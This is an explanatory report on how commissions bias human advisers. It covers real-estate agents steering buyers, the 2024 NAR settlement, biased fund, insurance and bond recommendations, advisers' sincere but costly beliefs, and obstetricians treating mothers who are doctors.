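NAR and the large brokerages give three reasons for denying that steering is a problem. The first is that steering would breach agents' fiduciary duty to their clients. But agents in Massachusetts and in the Redfin markets generally had that duty throughout, and low-commission homes still sold badly. Barry and colleagues know of no NAR member who has been seriously disciplined for steering. When CBC took its findings to the Ontario regulator, the regulator reminded agents of the law and referred the reporters to the industry association, which said that steering was not its responsibility.

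A buyer who never hears about a house cannot blame the agent for leaving it out. This undercuts another industry argument, that agents depend on repeat business and referrals and that clients would drop an agent who steered them. Reputation among other agents may encourage steering, because every sale needs the cooperation of the agent on the other side. One agent who called REX threatened to tell others not to work with its local agent.

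The third argument, that buyers can now find homes online, is stronger. In NAR's 2023 survey, 51% of buyers had found their home on the internet and 29% through their agent. In a survey from before the internet, 54% had found it through an agent. An agent can no longer hide a house from a client who is looking hard. But low-commission homes still sold more slowly in 2021, when almost every buyer searched online and Redfin was displaying the commission. Even when a client has found a house, an agent can exaggerate its faults or fail to arrange a viewing, as the CBC reporters found. Buyers also competed fiercely in 2021, which gave agents good reason to show clients everything available, so steering may be more common in normal years.

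### What the 2024 settlement changed

In 2023 a Missouri jury awarded home sellers $1.8 billion in a case against NAR and several brokerages. NAR settled in March 2024 for $418 million and agreed to new rules, which took effect that August. *Commissions and Omissions*, a Federal Reserve note (Banerjee and Paciorek, 2025), lists the main changes: agents can no longer advertise the buyer's agent's pay in the listing database, sellers no longer have to offer any, and buyers must sign a contract that states what their agent will earn.

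Earlier experience gave little reason to expect these rules to change much. In 2019, the database that serves Seattle stopped requiring sellers to offer buyers' agents a commission, yet more than 95% of Seattle listings in the Redfin data still offered the usual rate or more. Banerjee and Paciorek found no clear effect on commissions in 15 states that had already required written contracts with buyers, some since the 1990s. Nationally, the average rate for buyers' agents fell from about 3% in the late 1990s to about 2.7% by 2023. Rising house prices could explain more than half of that fall, since a lower percentage of a more expensive house still pays the agent well.

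The evidence since the settlement is thinner, partly because the databases that researchers used no longer show commissions. For *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings*, Cornelissen, McCann and Weiland (2026) surveyed 223 housing counsellors, who advise mostly first-time buyers, about a year after the rules changed. Only 7% agreed that their clients were paying smaller commissions than a year earlier, while 36% disagreed. Two thirds said that clients negotiated the fee only sometimes, rarely or never. These answers are the counsellors' impressions rather than measured rates. The Consumer Federation of America, which ran the survey with the National Urban League, had also campaigned for the new rules, though that should have made it keener to find a fall in commissions. Internal data from Redfin also showed little change.

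Who pays the buyer's agent seems to have changed more than how much the agent is paid. Only 26% of the counsellors said that sellers often or always covered the fee. Few counsellors saw poorer buyers having to drop out or go without an agent, which opponents of the settlement had warned would happen. Nine percent said that purchases often or always fell through because the buyer could not afford the fee, and 7% said that clients had difficulty finding an agent.

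A counsellor in Illinois who teaches clients to negotiate before they sign said that some had talked a 3% fee down to 2.5% on homes of about $250,000, saving them about $1,250. A counsellor in Oregon warned that a buyer with a reputation for haggling would struggle to find an agent.

### Why hiding the rate may not end steering

A buyer's agent who can't see the commission in the database can phone the listing agent or check the brokerage's website. Shortly after the settlement, NAR's president told members that they would "figure out how to efficiently communicate the information". Cornelissen and colleagues cite press reports of agents sharing the commission by email and text message, and even by playing particular films on the television during a viewing.

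The agent's contract with the buyer determines whether the agent has a reason to ask what a seller will pay. If the contract fixes the agent's pay at 2.5%, with the buyer making up whatever the seller does not pay, the agent gets $10,000 on a $400,000 house whichever seller the client chooses. The agent may still recommend sellers who contribute, but that saves the client money. If the contract instead guarantees 1% and lets the agent take up to 3% when the seller offers it, one $400,000 house may pay the agent $4,000 and another $12,000, so the agent again has a conflict of interest. Barry and colleagues think that such a contract might comply with the settlement. The law professor Tanya Monestier collected buyers' contracts after the settlement and found some that let agents raise their fee later, accept bonuses from sellers or take whatever the seller was offering.

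Steering could therefore have fallen even though commissions have not, if most buyers signed contracts of the first kind. It could also have grown, since buyers can no longer see on Redfin what each seller is offering. Finding out which happened would require the kind of data that the settlement removed from public view. Some homes are also no longer advertised publicly. In the counsellors' survey, 46% said clients at least sometimes struggled with "pocket listings", which agents market privately to selected buyers. A buyer cannot find these online if the agent doesn't mention them.

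### What full separation would do

A stricter remedy would forbid buyers' agents to take any money from sellers, much as some countries have banned commissions on financial advice. In the model with two identical houses, the buyer's agent would then earn $3,000, the cost of the work, instead of $10,000. The seller would pay the listing agent $6,000, which is twice that agent's cost because only one of the two houses sells. Total commission would fall from $20,000 to $9,000. Letting sellers set the two agents' pay separately would leave the total at $20,000, because sellers would cut the listing agent's pay to $6,000 and offer the other $14,000 to compete for the buyer's agent.

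The model leaves out a lot, including differences in skill between agents, but other work also suggests a large effect. Banerjee and Paciorek report an estimate by Kim (2025) that separating the two payments and letting the market set them would cut commissions by at least half. In Kim's analysis, house prices also fall, and both buyers and sellers gain. Buchak and colleagues (2024) instead expect prices to rise, because a home is worth more to its owner if it costs less to sell. They expect the higher prices to hurt first-time buyers.

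The main practical objection is that buyers who can barely raise a deposit can't also pay an agent in cash. Barry and colleagues answer that the buyer can add the agreed fee to the offer and have the seller pay the agent from the proceeds, so the mortgage still covers it. REX's chief executive said the company had done this around the country without trouble. The buyer would still set the amount, so sellers couldn't attract agents by offering them more. An agent on a percentage would still earn nothing unless the client bought, and slightly more if the client overpaid. An hourly fee, which some state-approved contracts already allow, would remove both incentives but give the agent a reason to prolong the search.

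## Do financial advisers paid by commission recommend worse products?

Much as home sellers used to pay the buyer's agent, fund companies pay the brokers who sell their funds, insurers pay the agents who sell their policies, and banks pay the brokers who sell their bonds. The client bears the cost through higher charges or lower returns, but rarely gets a bill for the advice.

### How the money reaches the adviser

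Mutual funds pay brokers in several ways. A *sales load* comes out of the client's money at purchase. With a 5% load, a client who invests $10,000 gets $9,500 in the fund, and the broker gets a share of the other $500. A *12b-1 fee*, named after the American rule that allows it, comes out of the fund's assets every year. In *revenue sharing*, the fund company passes some of its own income to the brokerage. Boyson (2019), in *The worst of both worlds?*, adds that some advisers' firms also run their own funds or sell insurance to the same clients.

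A client who reads the documents can find the total charge, but not how much of it goes to the adviser. Egan (2019) explains in *Brokers versus Retail Investors* that 12b-1 fees also cover marketing and other services, and that funds' more detailed filings with the regulator report only average payments. Egan compares two funds that track the same index of large American companies. Vanguard's charged 0.17% a year and Guggenheim's charged 2.28%, or $17 and $228 on a $10,000 investment. Someone who relies on an adviser to choose the fund may never see the two prices side by side.

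Insurance commissions can be much larger. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) reports that at one Indian bank that sells policies for MetLife, the seller could earn up to 35% of the first year's premium on a policy that includes savings and up to 25% on pure insurance. At India's state insurer, 500,000 rupees of cover cost 25,186 rupees a year with savings and 2,767 without. At the bank's maximum rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees in the first year from the first policy and about 700 from the second.

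Occasionally the commission is more than the most the client can earn. According to InvestmentNews' *Paging P.T. Barnum* (2010), Royal Bank of Scotland paid brokers a 2.75% commission to sell a three-month note that could yield at most 2.56%.

### Four portfolios in Boston

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2010), Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar sent trained auditors on 284 visits to advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008. Most of the advisers worked on commission for banks or investment firms, and very few charged clients directly. The auditors asked how to invest retirement savings of about $50,000 or $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each auditor one of four existing portfolios, chosen so that the client's and adviser's interests matched in some cases but not in others.

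| What the client already held | Visits | Advice that helps the client | Advice that pays the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in one industry that had done well the year before | 103 | Diversify | Encourage more such bets |
| 30% in the employer's shares | 62 | Diversify | Diversify |
| Low-fee index funds and bonds | 49 | Keep them, perhaps adding foreign shares | Switch to funds with higher fees |
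| A certificate of deposit (a fixed-term savings account) | 70 | Buy low-fee funds | Buy funds with higher fees |

An index fund copies a market index, so it costs little to run. The managers of an active fund choose its investments and charge more, and on average their investors get lower returns. The Boston advisers suggested active funds in 142 visits, exactly half, and index funds in only 21, or about 7.5%. In 84 visits, the adviser refused to say anything specific until the client moved money to the firm. Even without those visits, the share who suggested index funds is only about 11%.

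Advisers often praised auditors who already held index funds before criticizing their strategy. These auditors were 20 percentage points more likely than those betting on one industry to get a positive first reaction, but 40 points more likely to be told afterwards not to put more money into their current strategy. Switching from index funds to active funds with average fees would cost them about one percentage point a year, or $500 to $1,000. Mullainathan and colleagues calculate that this would shrink their savings by about 24% over 30 years.

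Advisers had a legitimate reason to suggest some change to the index portfolio, since it held only American investments. But a client can buy foreign shares through an index fund too, so this doesn't explain the preference for active funds. That preference also depended on the size of the account. Among clients with about $100,000, those with index funds were 66 percentage points more likely to hear a recommendation for active funds than those betting on one industry. Among clients with about $50,000, whose accounts would bring in half as much from the same percentage fee, there was no clear difference.

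Commissions do not explain everything the advisers did. Moving clients out of their employer's shares would have earned commissions and reduced the clients' risk. Mullainathan and colleagues estimate that holding so much of one stock costs a client with an $80,000 portfolio about $1,000 a year. But advisers were not clearly more likely to argue against the employer's shares than against the bet on one industry, and they suggested active funds to these clients less often than to any others. Perhaps they thought they would lose the client by criticising the client's employer. An adviser on commission has to make the sale, and agreeing with a client's mistake may be the easiest way to do that.

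Other parts of the advice were sound. In at least 70% of visits, advisers asked about age, income, occupation, children and workplace pensions, and on average they recommended a sensible mix of 66% shares, 24% bonds and 9% cash. Most also mentioned fees without prompting, though they often played them down, in one case by saying that a 2% fee was not much above the industry average. After 200 of the 284 visits, the auditor said they would go back to the same adviser with their own money.

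The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of advisers on a salary or hourly fee. The advice favoured products that paid advisers more, but many advisers may sincerely believe in active funds, and some buy them for themselves. The index portfolio, the most important case, was also tested in only 49 visits, because the financial crisis disrupted the advice business and the researchers had to stop early.

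### Life insurance in India

The right advice was easier to define for the products used in the insurance audits in India. *Term insurance* pays out only if the client dies within a set period. *Whole life* and *endowment* policies add savings, so the client gets money back at the end. Instead of paying 25,186 rupees a year for the endowment policy, a client could buy the term policy for 2,767 rupees and put the difference in government savings certificates, which paid 8%. Anagol and colleagues calculate that this client would have about 50% more money after 25 years, and that the client's family would receive more if the client died in any year before then.

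The endowment policy does so badly partly because its bonuses do not compound. On a guaranteed value of 625,000 rupees, a 4% bonus each year for 20 years adds 500,000 rupees. With compounding, it would add 744,452. Some people may want the discipline that savings policies impose, since a client who stops paying loses much of the money, but other Indian savings products also lock money away and pay more.

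In about two dozen early visits, every agent recommended a savings policy. The researchers then added a line to the script to rule out a need for help with saving discipline: auditors in the trial visits said they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank. With that line added, 9% of agents recommended term insurance. One agent asked a client who wanted term insurance, "Are you planning on killing yourself?" Another said it was not for women. At the end of the study, the researchers gave three auditors a bonus to put towards life insurance they chose themselves, and all three bought term insurance.

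In the main experiment, auditors were randomly assigned to say they needed either cheap cover or help with saving. They were separately randomized to say they had heard that either term or whole life insurance might be good for them. A good adviser would go by the need and correct the belief where the two conflicted. Saying they needed cheap cover made auditors 12 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation that included term insurance. Saying they had heard good things about term insurance raised the likelihood by almost as much, 10 points. The agents went along with mistaken beliefs even when correcting them would have earned a larger commission, much as the Boston advisers tolerated employer shares.

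Most agents who recommended term insurance added it to a savings policy. Agents recommended term insurance alone to 5% of the clients who needed only term insurance, and whole life alone to 74%. When clients both needed and asked about term insurance, agents who recommended it proposed 2.3 million rupees of cover for about 31,000 rupees a year, while agents who recommended whole life proposed 522,000 rupees of cover for about 28,000. The premiums were similar even though the cover differed by a factor of more than four, which fits the auditors' account that agents usually began by working out how much the client could afford to pay.

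### Rivals, informed clients and disclosure

Anagol and colleagues also tested three things that might improve the advice. One was competition, which some auditors suggested by saying that their information came from another agent they were thinking of buying from, instead of from a friend. This made no difference overall. But when clients needed term insurance and had heard that whole life was good, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in the proposal, since they could win the sale by showing that the rival had been wrong. They were still no more likely to recommend term insurance alone to these clients. The result comes from one subgroup, and the abstract of the published version, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), no longer mentions it.

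In another experiment, some auditors said they had shopped around and knew the different types of policy, while others said they did not understand insurance very well. Those who claimed to be informed were 10 percentage points more likely to get a proposal that included term insurance, though the evidence for this is weak. Agents were no more likely to tell them that term insurance was all they needed, and asked both groups for about the same premium.

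The third test used a rule that, from 1 July 2010, required Indian agents to disclose their commission on *unit-linked* policies, which invest the client's savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges, so the only new information for clients was how much of that money went to the agent. Auditors asked about unit-linked policies in visits shortly before and after the change. The share of agents who recommended one fell from 80 to 90% before the change to a weekly figure of between 40 and 65% afterwards.

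The disclosure rule did not lead to better advice for clients. Agents switched to ordinary whole life policies, which also paid high commissions but didn't require disclosure, and recommended term insurance no more often than before. The researchers met more agents of the state insurer after the change, which could have affected the comparison. After adjusting for this and other differences between visits, unit-linked recommendations fell by 19 points overall and by about 30 among the state insurer's agents. The agents evidently preferred not to reveal their commission. A rule that covered every policy could have a quite different effect, because agents couldn't avoid disclosure by switching products.

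The agents may not have known how poor the savings policies were. The official study guide for Indian agents taught that no other product could replicate whole life insurance. Anagol and colleagues later surveyed agents and concluded that both commissions and limited knowledge led to the bad advice.

### Two bonds that differ only in their interest

Ignorance is less likely to explain a bad recommendation when two products are identical except for the interest they pay. Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, found such pairs among *reverse convertibles*. These bonds pay high interest, but if the price of a particular share falls below a set level, the bank repays the investor with a fixed number of those shares instead of cash. The shares may be worth much less than the original investment.

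On 30 June 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two of these bonds, both lasting one year and linked to Microsoft shares, which then cost $28.35. If Microsoft never closed below $22.68 during the year, investors would get all their money back. If it did close below that price, they would get 35.27 Microsoft shares for every $1,000 invested, though never more than the original sum. One bond paid 11.25% interest and the other 9%. The table shows what this meant for a $10,000 investment.

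| | 11.25% bond | 9% bond |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $1,125 | $900 |
| Client's total if Microsoft never closes below $22.68 | $11,125 | $10,900 |
| Client's total if Microsoft ends the year at $20 | $8,179 | $7,954 |
| Broker's fee, from JPMorgan | $215 | $309 |

The client is $225 worse off with the 9% bond whatever happens to Microsoft, which makes it a dominated product. JPMorgan pays $225 less in interest on it and $94 more in fees to the broker, so it saves $131. Clients bought more than ten times as much of the 9% bond as of the other one.

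Egan collected data on 3,066 one-year reverse convertible bonds issued in the United States between 2008 and 2012. Of these, 142 belonged to sets in which one bond was better than another. On average, the better bond paid 1.6 percentage points more interest, while the worse one paid the broker a fee 1.12 percentage points higher. Clients bought 16% more of the worse bonds than of the better ones. According to the published version of the paper, brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the worse bonds.

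Clients' failure to shop around would not explain why the worse bond sells more. Suppose 100 clients come across the two Microsoft bonds at random. The 50 who see the better one first will buy it. Of the 50 who see the worse one first, some will buy it and the rest will keep looking until they find the better one. The better bond should therefore sell more, even if most clients don't shop around. Something must be directing clients towards the worse bond, and Egan argues that it is the broker's fee.

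This is the strongest evidence of steering in the three studies, because nothing about the client's needs could make the 9% bond the right choice. It is less certain whether the brokers or their firms did the steering. If one brokerage carried only the 9% bond, its brokers could not have offered the other, and the conflict of interest arose when the firm and the bank agreed on terms. The clients lost the same amount either way. One would not expect them to be easy targets, since the typical buyers had incomes and liquid assets of more than $100,000 each, according to Egan.

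Across all the bonds in the data, those with higher fees sold more and tended to pay less interest for the same risk. Egan built a model of how brokers choose which bonds to show and how long clients keep looking. In the 2014 version, aligning brokers' pay with their clients' interests raises returns for clients by 0.8 percentage points a year. Alpha Architect (2020), an investment firm's blog, reports that the published estimate is higher, at 0.95 to 1.2 points. Clients would still have to search for a good bond. In the 2014 version, the time and delay of searching cost the average client $207 on a $10,000 investment.

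### Where fund investors' money goes

Far more people own mutual funds than reverse convertibles. Bergstresser, Chalmers and Tufano (2009) compared American funds sold through brokers with funds that investors bought in other ways. The brokers' funds charged substantially higher fees and did worse even before fees, and brokers did not stop clients from chasing past returns. According to Anagol and colleagues' summary, the brokers' clients were slightly less educated than other investors but otherwise much like them.

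Christoffersen, Evans and Musto (2013) used regulatory filings to measure how much each fund paid brokers. Funds that paid more attracted more money, especially when the brokers did not work for the fund company. Funds that gave brokers a larger share of the sales load later performed worse. Larger revenue-sharing payments, which continue as long as the client stays invested, did not predict worse performance. A possible explanation is that a broker who has already received a one-off payment has less reason to care how the fund performs.

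Both studies compare funds that differ in many ways, so neither isolates the effect of commissions as well as the comparison of paired bonds does. Del Guercio and Reuter have argued that expensive funds may come with services that investors value but returns don't measure, such as help with planning or someone to call when markets fall.

### What would the client have done alone?

A biased adviser may still be better than none for clients like the Boston auditors with all their savings in a certificate of deposit. If shares return six percentage points a year more than cash, as Mullainathan and colleagues assume in one example, a client who moves half of the money into shares can expect to gain three points a year. Even if the adviser's funds cost one point more than index funds, the client still comes out well ahead on average, though with more risk. A client who already owns index funds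 and switches to the adviser's funds loses the extra point.

Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, studied this question in the retirement plan of Oregon's public universities. For some years, new employees could choose to invest through a broker, and those with less financial experience were more likely to do so. The plan later closed this option to new employees. By then, its investment menu included *target-date funds*, which hold a mix of shares and bonds and reduce risk as retirement approaches.

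Chalmers and Reuter used earlier employees' choices to predict which newcomers would have wanted a broker. This group's use of target-date funds rose the most once brokers were no longer available, so these funds are a reasonable guess at what the brokers' clients would have held without a broker. The clients' actual portfolios were about as risky as portfolios built from target-date funds but earned lower returns, partly because the brokers' fees averaged 0.9% a year. The clients also put more money into the funds that paid brokers more.

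The inexperienced employees in this plan would have done better without the brokers, but only because the plan offered a decent alternative that required no expertise. The result is weak evidence of how brokers affect people who would otherwise leave their savings in the bank or sell everything in a crash.

### The $17 billion estimate

In 2015, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that conflicts of interest among advisers cost Americans $17 billion a year. The estimate covers only individual retirement accounts, which people open themselves or use for savings from a former employer's plan. The council estimated that $1.7 trillion in these accounts was in products that typically pay advisers, mainly mutual funds with sales loads and variable annuities like the ones Elaine Toffel bought. Drawing on academic research, including the study by Christoffersen and colleagues, it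 concluded that conflicted advice lowers returns by about one percentage point a year, which comes to $17 billion on $1.7 trillion.

Both numbers are rough, and the estimate scales with each. If the loss were half a percentage point, the cost would be $8.5 billion. The fund studies used data from the 1990s and 2000s, and fund fees have fallen since. They also covered only mutual funds, so applying their results to annuities assumes that annuity buyers lose about as much. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, objected that most of the money in funds with sales loads is in the better ones, so the average fund's performance overstates the loss on the average dollar. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out savings held outside retirement accounts.

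The deeper disagreement is over what conflicted advice should be compared with. The council compared savers who got conflicted advice with savers who held similar investments without it. Critics in the industry replied that without commissions, many people with small accounts would get no advice and would save less or invest badly. The Oregon study supports the council's comparison where savers have a simple, low-cost default fund, but individual retirement accounts generally have no such default. The $17 billion is therefore closer to what savers could gain from equally good advice without the conflict than to what they would gain if they had no adviser.

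## How much bad advice is honest error?

Savers would recover the $17 billion only if advisers changed their advice once commissions ended. Some advisers probably would not, because they buy the same expensive funds for themselves.

### What Canadian advisers did with their own savings

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) studied two Canadian firms whose advisers sold mutual funds on commission. The records from 1999 to 2013 cover 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who kept savings of their own at their firm. The advisers could recommend any company's funds and had no fiduciary duty. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it.

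| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money in index or target-date funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average rank of funds bought, by the previous year's return (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly trading in ordinary accounts, as a share of the portfolio | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly charges of the funds bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Yearly return compared with the benchmark, after all fees and commissions | −3.2% | −3.0% |

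The last row shows how far each group's returns fell short of a passive mix of investments with similar risks. In a year when that mix gained 8%, clients and advisers would both have gained about 5%. Most of the shortfall came from fund charges. Before charges, neither group's returns differed from those of the passive mix by more than chance would explain.

Estate agents got higher prices for their own homes than for their clients', but these advisers earned hardly any better returns for themselves than for their clients. Before fees, their own investments did about half a percentage point worse than their clients', and they caught up only because they earned commissions on their own purchases. In the journal version, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) put the difference after all fees at between −0.10 and +0.16 percentage points a year, depending on the model. If advisers' own results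 show the best they could do, deliberate betrayal explains very little of the three points.

The records suggest that clients followed their advisers' tastes rather than choosing advisers who already shared them. When an adviser died, retired or quit, the firm usually passed the whole group of clients to one colleague. About 1% of a client's purchases matched the new adviser's own before the switch, and that share rose more than fourfold afterwards. Clients with more financial knowledge paid slightly higher fees, so advisers were not saving the most expensive funds for naive clients.

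### Were the advisers keeping up appearances?

An adviser might buy expensive funds just to be able to tell clients, "I own this one myself." This is plausible because, if it kept clients buying, the commissions could far exceed the adviser's own losses. In *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the study that used three firms, the average adviser had about C$127,000 of personal savings at the firm and C$5.1 million of clients' money. A 3% shortfall on the savings would cost C$3,800 a year, while a 0.5% commission on the clients' money would bring in about C$25,000.

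If advisers bought expensive funds to persuade clients, they should stop once they leave the industry and have no clients. More than 400 advisers left during the study, and nearly 90% of them kept their portfolios at their old firm. They went on buying active funds that were, relative to similar funds, as expensive as before. They still favoured funds that had recently done well, though slightly less than before, and they traded more.

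Two other results count against the idea that advisers invest like their clients only for show. Doing so would cost advisers with large savings more, so they should be the least willing to do it, but they matched their clients' investments more closely than other advisers did. Advisers would also have earned 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. Their other purchases were even more expensive and less diversified, whereas an adviser who was pretending would have chosen better funds for the rest of the portfolio.

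The evidence from advisers who left has a gap, because someone else at their old firm may have advised them afterward. Financial institutions also helped fund the research, giving Previtero's university C$55,000 and the data. Those institutions have reason to welcome the finding that advisers are sincere, but not the 3% shortfall.

### Trades that helped only the adviser

The 2015 version also found trades that are hard to explain by sincere belief. Clients had 64% of their money in *back-end load* funds. When a client puts $10,000 into such a fund, the fund company typically pays the adviser's side $500 at once and $50 a year afterwards. A client who sells early pays a penalty that starts at about 5% and disappears after seven years. At that point the adviser can move the client to a *front-end load* fund, which typically pays $100 a year, or to another back-end fund, which pays a new $500.

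In a typical month, clients sold between 1 and 2% of their remaining holdings of either type. Sales of back-end funds jumped at exactly 84 months. Few of these clients seem to have been waiting for the penalty to end because they needed the cash or wanted a different investment. In 88.5% of these sales the client bought another fund, compared with 70.9% in other months. Of the clients who bought another fund, 87.6% bought the same type again, compared with 37.5% in other months.

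The harm was probably small. Advisers used only about 18% of these switches to lock the client in again, and mostly moved clients to funds that paid the adviser a higher yearly commission. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that clients must lose, because all commissions ultimately come out of their investments. That is true of clients as a group, but a client whose new fund has the same charges as the old one may lose nothing except some tax.

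These trades are compatible with the evidence that advisers were sincere, because an adviser makes several decisions for a client. Advisers seem to have chosen which fund to recommend largely by what they believed, but they seem to have decided which version of it to recommend, and when to switch, partly by what paid them more. When advisers bought the same fund for themselves as for a client, they chose the version with the same fee arrangement only 45% of the time. Believing that a fund manager will beat the market doesn't explain preferring one fee arrangement over another, or why the Boston advisers steered clients out of index funds mainly when the account was large.

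Linnainmaa and colleagues also tried to compare the influence of advisers' pay and beliefs. Differences in advisers' pay per dollar of client money explained only 0.4% of the variation in how much their clients chased past returns. Adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 11.2%. But all these advisers worked on commission, so if commissions push them all equally towards active funds, comparing them will not detect it. Beliefs explain more of the differences between commissioned advisers than pay does, but the study does not show what advisers would recommend without commissions.

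### Firms and markets can select believers

Even when every adviser is sincere, pay can determine who becomes an adviser and who stays one. Suppose two honest advisers each look after C$5 million. One believes in active funds and earns a 1% commission, or C$50,000 a year. The other believes in index funds that pay no commission, so earns nothing unless clients pay a fee directly. After a few years, only the first may still be in business. Neither has lied, but clients looking for an adviser will mostly find people who believe in active funds.

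Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016) call the advice "well-meaning, but misguided" in a draft, and suggest that this selection starts even earlier, since people who think active management wastes money are less likely to want the job. In the 2018 version, advisers who had been clients of the firms before they joined already chased returns and bought expensive funds. Their habits changed little when they began advising and then stayed stable for up to ten years, so the firms do not seem to have trained them to invest this way. However, some of them may have picked up these habits from their own advisers.

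Clients did not correct the problem by leaving. Advisers who bought costly and poorly diversified funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than their peers. Each year, 98.9% of advisers with more than 100 clients stayed in business, compared with 81.2% of those with five or fewer.

A firm could also hire and promote people who sincerely like its most profitable products. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise this possibility for other settings but doubt that it applies to their sample, where the advisers were franchisees and the firms checked little beyond their licences. If a firm does hire this way, the conflict of interest is between the firm and the client, and an investigator won't find it by questioning the adviser.

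### Agents can talk themselves into it

Pay can also change what a person believes. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen tested this by varying whether advisers learned about their bonus before or after judging the products. Advisers who judged the products first gave less biased advice.

*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) used the same idea in experiments with more than 9,000 participants. An adviser recommends one of two products to a client who knows nothing about them. Each product is an urn of five balls, and the client gets the value of one ball drawn at random. Product A has three $2 balls and two worth nothing, so it pays $1.20 on average. Product B is equally likely to have four $2 balls or two. The adviser sees one ball drawn from B and gets 15 cents for recommending whichever product carries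 the commission.

If the ball is worth nothing, the chance that B is the good version falls from one half to one quarter, and B is worth $1.00 on average. An adviser who gets a commission on B can earn 15 cents by recommending it, which costs the client 20 cents. If the ball is worth $2, B is worth about $1.33 on average, and the conflict arises when the commission is on A.

Every adviser learned both facts before making a recommendation, and only the order differed. When the facts conflicted, advisers who saw the ball first were more likely to recommend the better product for the client. When the facts did not conflict, the order made no difference. An adviser who was deliberately lying would give the same advice in either order, so some of the bias must have arisen while advisers were judging the product. Their stated beliefs fit this explanation. When the ball was bad news for their commission,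 their estimates of B's quality stayed closer to 50–50, as if they had partly ignored the ball.

Many advisers seem to have anticipated this. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let them choose the order, 41% were willing to pay to see the commission first and 30% to see the ball first. Each adviser then had a 75% chance of getting the order they preferred. Among advisers who got it and faced a conflict, those who preferred to see the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who preferred to see the ball first. The gap disappeared among advisers who did not get their preferred order.

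A belief acquired this way can outlast the payment. In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche (2016) asked advisers to recommend one of three gambles, the riskiest of which would appeal to very few people. More than half recommended the riskiest gamble when offered a small bonus for it, but almost nobody did without the bonus. The advisers then chose a gamble for themselves, with no bonus for anyone. Just under 10% of those who had never been offered a bonus chose the riskiest one, compared with almost three times that share of those who had. When they advised a second client, again without a bonus, 30% of the advisers from the bonus group still recommended the riskiest gamble, and almost none of the others did.

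Chen and Gesche argue that advisers who switched to a different gamble would be admitting that they had made the first recommendation for the bonus, so those who dislike that thought persuade themselves that the risky gamble was a good choice. The experiment involved small stakes and only two recommendations, so it cannot show how long such a belief lasts over a career.

It does affect how to read the Canadian data. Many of the advisers whom the bonus had swayed dropped the risky gamble once the bonus was gone, but some later chose it for themselves, and those advisers would pass a test that compares their own investments with their clients'. Because they chose it when no bonus was on offer, they might also pass the test of what advisers do after leaving the industry. The Canadian evidence is good reason to think that most advisers were not lying about which funds they liked, but commissions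 may still have helped to form those opinions.

### What sincere error means for remedies

A fiduciary duty would change little for advisers who already invest their own money the way they invest their clients' money, and most of the Canadian advisers did. Banning commissions removes the reason to choose a particular fee version or to switch funds after seven years, but an adviser who believes in active funds can keep recommending them. Chen and Gesche expect bans to take a long time to work on people who have spent years earning commissions.

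A ban could still improve advice by changing who stays in the job, since advisers who believe in the advice that pays them would lose their advantage. This would also be slow. If 98.9% of established advisers stay each year, about 90% will still be there after ten years, though a ban that cut their incomes would drive some out sooner.

Correcting advisers' mistaken beliefs directly would mean training advisers or making licences harder to get. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that regulators would then have to define good advice, which would limit investors' choices, and that barriers to entry could make advice more expensive. In the 2015 version of their paper, they instead suggest showing clients what they pay and how their funds have done against a reasonable passive alternative.

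Sincere advisers also pass most tests for dishonesty. They can truthfully say that they own the fund they recommend, and their emails will contain no evidence of a plan to cheat. Checks on the advice itself, such as an audit study or a comparison of clients' returns with a cheap benchmark, work better because they catch mistaken advisers as well as dishonest ones.

Where pay distorts judgement, a firm could have staff assess products before they learn what commission each one pays. This will not help with people who believed in active funds before anyone paid them to, or with advisers who already know the commission rates. It would probably have to be compulsory, because the people who need it most may not volunteer. In Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiment, some advisers who wanted to see their commission first had to look at the evidence on product quality first. They gave less self-serving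 advice than those who wanted to see the commission first and did.

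## Are clients who know more, or can check, treated better?

An adviser who exploits ignorance has reason to be more careful with an accountant than with a novice, while one who sincerely believes in expensive funds will recommend them to both. In Chicago, estate agents sold their own homes for more than their clients' homes, and the gap was smaller where owners could easily compare prices. Hidden differences between houses could also explain the smaller gap. Medicine allows better tests because some patients are doctors, and because researchers can vary what a patient seems to know and whether the doctor profits.

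### When the mother is a doctor

American obstetricians usually earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, and the operation takes less time on average. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, put the difference in pay at $369, using the rates of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. A woman in labour can't easily get a second opinion, but she is harder to mislead if she is a doctor, because American medical schools teach all their students some obstetrics.

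Johnson and Rehavi matched California's birth records for 1996–2005 with the state's register of doctors. They kept first births of a single baby to mothers aged 24 to 45, in families where at least one parent had a degree. This left 582,528 births, 3,286 of them to doctors. In most hospitals, the caesarean rate for doctors was 2.1 percentage points lower than the 29.1% rate for comparable mothers, making doctors about 7% less likely to have the operation.

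The whole difference arose after labour had begun. Mothers who were doctors were 11% less likely than other mothers to have an unscheduled caesarean, a decision for which the obstetrician often has to judge whether a slow labour has gone on too long. They were just as likely to have a scheduled caesarean, for which the guidelines are mostly clear.

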